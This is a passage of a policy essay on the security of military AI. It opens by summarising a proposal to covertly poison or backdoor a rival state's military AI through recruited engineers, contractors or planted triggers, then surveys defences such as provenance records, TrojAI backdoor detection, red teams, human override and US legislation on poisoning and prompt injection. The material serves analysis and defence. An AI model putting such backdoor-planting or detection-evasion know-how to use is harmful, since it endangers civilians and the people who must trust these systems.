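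According to Conti, recruiting an engineer who works on the rival's AI would be the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Agents could also reach the data through a laboratory, university or contractor. They might introduce small errors that build up over time, or plant a backdoor.

Conti's legal case rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers covert action. These are secret operations to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the government's role, and they require a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti cites the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a precedent for cooperation between the intelligence agencies and the military. That raid was over in one night, but a poisoned model might stay in use for years, under leaders who had never approved the operation or even heard of it.

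A president's approval can make an operation lawful under U.S. law, but the operation may still violate international law. Conti acknowledges that the law of armed conflict does not apply to such operations in peacetime, but recommends following three of its principles. Under these principles, the United States would corrupt only military systems, act only when it gains a concrete military advantage, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with that advantage.

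These principles would be hard to apply. Poisoned data could reach a hospital or an aid agency through shared datasets, and planners would have to estimate the harm from mistakes that a foreign army's software might make years later. A model that mistakes American vehicles for civilian ones may also mistake civilian vehicles for American ones, and its owner may fire at the civilians. Conti suggests designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations, which would reduce this danger if the trigger worked as intended. The article also warns that the rival might blame the United States for any civilian deaths.

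Rivals could also retaliate in kind, and Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military uses open, commercial and foreign data. The proposal's two promised benefits also conflict, because a hidden backdoor's usefulness depends on the rival trusting its AI, and the rival will hesitate only after losing that trust. A suspicious rival will look for the poison and may retrain the model. If the United States just wants the rival to hesitate, it might achieve that by spreading a rumour, without corrupting anything.

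The article does not discuss nuclear weapons, a serious omission because it lists command systems among the possible targets. If a rival used the same models or sensors for its conventional and nuclear forces, poison meant for a conventional battle could also affect its nuclear warning systems. A rival that found the poison during a crisis might conclude that a first strike was about to begin. As Gartzke and Lindsay point out, the target of a cyber intrusion often cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack, since both use many of the same methods.

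The case for poisoning is strongest when the target is a purely conventional system and a war is already under way. Conti warns planners against claiming that corrupted data will "ensure" mistakes, because it only makes them more likely. An air force could benefit if enemy missiles missed its aircraft somewhat more often. A leader considering a nuclear first strike would need to be much closer to certain, but officials might describe the same operation to that leader without mentioning that it only makes mistakes more likely.

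## Tests, safeguards and agreements between states

Each safeguard for a military AI works against some kinds of interference but not others. A record of where the training data came from can expose a swapped file, but not an inflatable decoy launcher. Technical safeguards also do little to reduce a rival's exaggerated fear of the system. Governments have to address that fear by changing how they deploy their forces or by talking to each other.

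### Records of where data came from

Developers can record who collected each item of data, which sensor produced it, who labelled it and who changed it later. Software computes a short code for each file, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file, and the person responsible signs the hash digitally. Before training, the software computes the hashes again and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the signed one. The same check can reveal that an intruder has changed a finished model's weights.

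If a labelling contractor turns out to work for a foreign intelligence service, the owner can also use these records to find every image the contractor handled and every model trained on those images. But a signature proves only who vouched for a file. A supplier can sign a model that contains a backdoor, and an authentic photograph can show an exercise that was staged to mislead.

Spot checks can catch some false labels. If a contractor has mislabelled 250 of 100,000 images, an owner who checks 1,000 at random has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if there are 250 poisoned web pages in a collection of a billion, a random sample of a million has only a 22 per cent chance of including one, and the checker would still have to recognise that it was poisoned. Provenance records and spot checks therefore suit small, closed collections of military images much better than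 the public text that language models learn from.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors in models trained by others. In early rounds, the organisers trained large sets of image classifiers, planted backdoors in half of them and asked research teams to identify the affected models.

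Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for statistical differences between the parameters of clean and poisoned models. Others used trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes a model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. The programme's final report also describes "natural" Trojans, patterns that have this effect even though nobody planted them. Such a pattern is a real weakness, but finding one does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

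A detector that does well in such a contest may give much less reliable alerts in practice. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, about 95 per cent of its alerts are correct, but that falls to about 15 per cent if only one model in 100 is poisoned. The detector is still worth using in the second case, because a model that passes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being poisoned instead of 1 per cent. These figures hold only for the kinds of backdoor on which the developers measured the detector. An enemy can design a new kind, and cryptographers have proved that inspectors cannot find some backdoors.

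### Teams that attack the system

Robustness research deals with manipulated inputs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which ended in 2024. Its public results include Armory, software for testing defences against the same attacks under the same conditions, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. These tools make it harder for a developer to claim that a defence works after testing it only against a weak attack. They did not produce a general defence, and adaptive attacks have since beaten most of the language-model defences that researchers tested.

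Laboratory attacks also do not show whether a trick would change the outcome of a battle. A patch might fool a drone's camera, for instance, while its radar still finds the target. DARPA's SABER programme, announced in 2025, aims to test this by building a team that attacks complete battlefield systems with a mix of physical, electronic, cyber and AI methods. Detailed results would help an enemy, so the public may see few of them.

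An attack team needs the design, a working copy, enough time, permission to use any method an enemy might use, and independence from the office that wants to deploy the system. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether AI systems work against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

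### What passing a test proves

Test attacks can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because another team, or the same team with more time or access, might find one.

Testers cannot try every input that might trigger a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, and a computer trying 1,000 a second would take more than six years to test them all. With twelve letters it would take about three million years. A photograph can contain vastly more possible triggers, and a trigger might work only at a certain time or in combination with another signal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that hidden behaviour can persist after adversarial testing. Mathematical guarantees avoid the need to try every case, but they cover only small changes to the input.

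If two teams test the same system independently, comparing their findings gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 25, with 10 on both lists, so that together they have found 35. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 25 are probably about half of the total. This suggests that there are about 50 weaknesses, 15 of them still unknown. The estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find and that the teams work differently. If they use the same tools, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Both teams may also miss a carefully hidden backdoor.

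Test results also go out of date, because an update can introduce a new fault and an enemy can invent an attack after the test. The owner therefore has to plan for the AI to fail even if it has passed every test.

### Independent warning

One precaution is to require a second source before acting on a warning. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years.

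Now suppose that both signals pass through one AI, and that a fault in it makes both sensors appear to show an attack on one day in 2,000. The other half of each sensor's errors are its own. The chance of a double false alarm on any day is

1/2,000 + (1/2,000)² ≈ 1/2,000,

or about once in five and a half years. The operators see two sources that agree, but nearly every double false alarm comes from the one AI. A hundred more sensors connected to the same AI would not make this fault any rarer.

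The difference affects how leaders should interpret an alarm. In the earlier example of false alarms, the chance of attack was about 91 per cent when two independent systems both raised an alarm. With the shared fault, it would be about 2 per cent.

The US military still has strong reasons to combine its sensors. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe Pathfinder, a system that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. The data used to be held in separate systems, so nobody could see all of it together. Operators can now assess threats faster. Any system of this kind could have a shared fault, though nothing in their account suggests that Pathfinder does.

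An owner can keep the benefits of a combined picture while sending at least one sensor's data to a separate crew through different software. This protects against accidents and attacks on the AI, but not against an enemy that deceives both sensors. It also doesn't help if the crew looks at the combined picture before making its own assessment.

### Working without the AI, and overruling it

If an AI starts behaving strangely in a crisis, its owner needs a fallback mode that lets people work without it. They might use raw sensor displays, telephone links and a simpler program with fixed rules. A fallback helps against hacking, flooding and a newly discovered backdoor. It can fail if it relies on the same network as the AI, or if staff have not practised with it for years.

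An enemy might also provoke the switch to manual processing. If people can process only 50 reports an hour and the AI normally handles 1,000, forcing the owner to turn the AI off may be as useful to the enemy as corrupting it. The owner should therefore decide beforehand which reports to process by hand. The display must also distinguish "no attack detected" from "system not working", or an operator could mistake a failure for good news.

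The Senate committee's draft would require ways to intervene in or stop a system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how it selected targets. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a separate proposal that would require designated people to have documented authority and the practical ability to override an AI in high-consequence decisions. Practical ability is harder to ensure than authority, because an officer who is allowed to refuse a recommendation still needs time to check it and evidence that didn't come from the same model.

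Training can help operators use that ability. If a system is right 99.9 per cent of the time and an operator reviews 20 recommendations a day, a mistake will appear only about once every 50 days. Supervisors could insert one false recommendation a day into exercises so that operators keep practising spotting mistakes. Airport security staff train in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags.

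The drills should also include correct recommendations that look surprising. An operator who learns only to reject recommendations may reject a true warning, as the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification in 1988. Drills can prepare people only for mistakes that the drill designers have thought of, which may not resemble what an enemy has planted.

### American law in December 2026

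Congress addressed several of these dangers in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Many of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions are about adopting AI faster, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the defence secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for all of the department's AI. The policy had to cover model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction, data leakage, jailbreaks, attacks through suppliers and serialization attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model. The secretary also had to review existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026, including on the risks of AI software that staff use without permission and of models from foreign countries of concern.

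The *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Its definition of AI technology includes training data, weights and the software used to evaluate a model, so the framework should protect tests as well as models. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. But the secretary must weigh this security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Section 1515 (2025) requires the department to add AI threats to its cybersecurity training within a year of the act.

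These provisions target hacking and corrupted data or models. They contain much less on decoys, staged behaviour or leaders who trust an accurate system too much. Another provision, section 1533, requires a standard way of assessing AI models, which could help reduce overconfidence. Lawfare doubts that the Pentagon will make this framework as safety-oriented as the law's wording suggests, although it sees more agreement between the Pentagon and Congress on cybersecurity.

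The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, so its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't apply to software that ranks targets for a person to approve. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves them, and keep readable records of the AI's reasoning.

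The bill for fiscal year 2027 may change some of this. In June 2026, the Senate committee approved a draft that would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". In July, a vote in the full Senate to begin debate on the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against. The House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House. The bill was not yet law on that date, and the ban in the committee's draft was not binding.

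### Human control of nuclear weapons

American policy keeps people in control of nuclear launches. Under section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), AI should compromise neither the process for checking that orders are genuine nor "the principle requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the 2022 promise of a human "in the loop" and told the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decisions.

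The promise covers actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as executing it, so it is broader than a ban on automatic launch. But a person involved in those actions can still pass on a false assessment. The Senate draft's ban would not prevent this either, because it concerns the launch decision itself. The draft also would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. That bill's text, the *SAM AI Bill* (2026), also classes decision support in time-sensitive operations as a high-consequence use of AI.

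China has made a similar commitment. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House's account, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is one sentence in a meeting summary, with no definitions, inspections or penalties. It rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but both countries can still use AI for warning, intelligence and advice. France and Britain have made comparable statements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* does not list Russia among the states that have done so.

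Neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping its promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides accepted the result. No comparable measurement shows what a model will do, or whether the officer who approves its output considers it first. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough for rival experts to accept.

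### Measures to correct false beliefs

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for a treaty on military AI. Governments are still working out what they want from the technology, private companies are leading its development, and negotiations could outlast a generation of models. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two countries have also lost an example of formal limits to build on.

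Confidence-building measures are less demanding. States exchange information, allow observers, agree on rules of conduct or limit the readiness of their forces to avoid a war that none of them wants. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which sets out shared norms but has no means of enforcement.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which gave the American and Soviet navies procedures for notifying each other and sharing information. Suppose state A's uncrewed boat rams state B's patrol ship. A blames a software fault, but B cannot tell how autonomous the boat was and may suspect an attack. If A had told B earlier that its boats sail in circles when they lose their navigation signal, B could check whether the boat's track matched that description.

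This would make an honest explanation more believable, but A could also disguise a deliberate collision as the fault it had described. If a third state had subverted the boat, A might not know the cause. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime and thinks the original agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. Even so, a new one would take little effort, and the United States and China already talk about incidents at sea.

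**Limits on basing.** A could agree to keep its fast weapons away from B's launchers, which would reassure B however good A's tracking AI is. In the earlier example, one weapon was enough to destroy a launcher if it arrived within three minutes. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers 40 kilometres in that time. From 400 kilometres away, it would take half an hour, and A would need more than 50 weapons to destroy one launcher.

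The calculation assumes the missile receives no new information in flight. If A can keep updating the missile's course, distance protects the launcher less, though it still gives B more time to notice the attack and disrupt the link. B can watch airfields and large ships by satellite, but submarines and missiles hidden in containers are much harder to count. A would also have to move weapons that its allies may rely on for their defence.

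**Dialogue about failures.** A also benefits if B's warning system works properly, since a false alarm could lead B to attack A. The two could discuss how shared software can make otherwise independent sensors fail together, how to train operators to question an AI, or what went wrong in systems they have retired. These talks might make leaders on both sides less confident in their own AI without revealing a current weakness.

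More specific help is riskier. Horowitz suggests looking for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. These locks make a weapon safer without making it more destructive. The AI equivalent is unclear, because a method that helps a warning model recognise false signals might also help a targeting model distinguish launchers from decoys.

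### Reassurance without exposing a weakness

Openness can put a state at a disadvantage even when its purpose is peaceful. In the example of the uncrewed boat, B learns from A's warning that jamming the navigation signal will disable A's boats. If A shows B the test results of a poor tracking system, B learns how to hide from it and may suspect that A made the system fail on purpose. A state can therefore say little that is both safe and convincing about how well its AI works, but it can say more about where it keeps its weapons and who has to approve their use.

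Even a promise about procedure can reveal a weakness. Suppose state A announces that it will not launch nuclear weapons unless two separately processed sources confirm an attack. State B now has less reason to fear a false alarm. But suppose B has a 30 per cent chance of blinding each source, independently. If A needed only one source to respond, B would have to blind both to hold up the response, and would succeed 9 per cent of the time. Under the announced rule, B needs to blind only one, and its chance of blinding at least one is 51 per cent.

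A state with missile submarines at sea can accept that delay because it can retaliate after the attack. A state that expects to lose its launchers within minutes may be unwilling to. Horowitz similarly expects states with less secure forces to be less willing to sign an agreement on human control. A vulnerable state could first make its forces harder to destroy, with more hiding places or better-protected communications, and then adopt the two-source rule at less risk.
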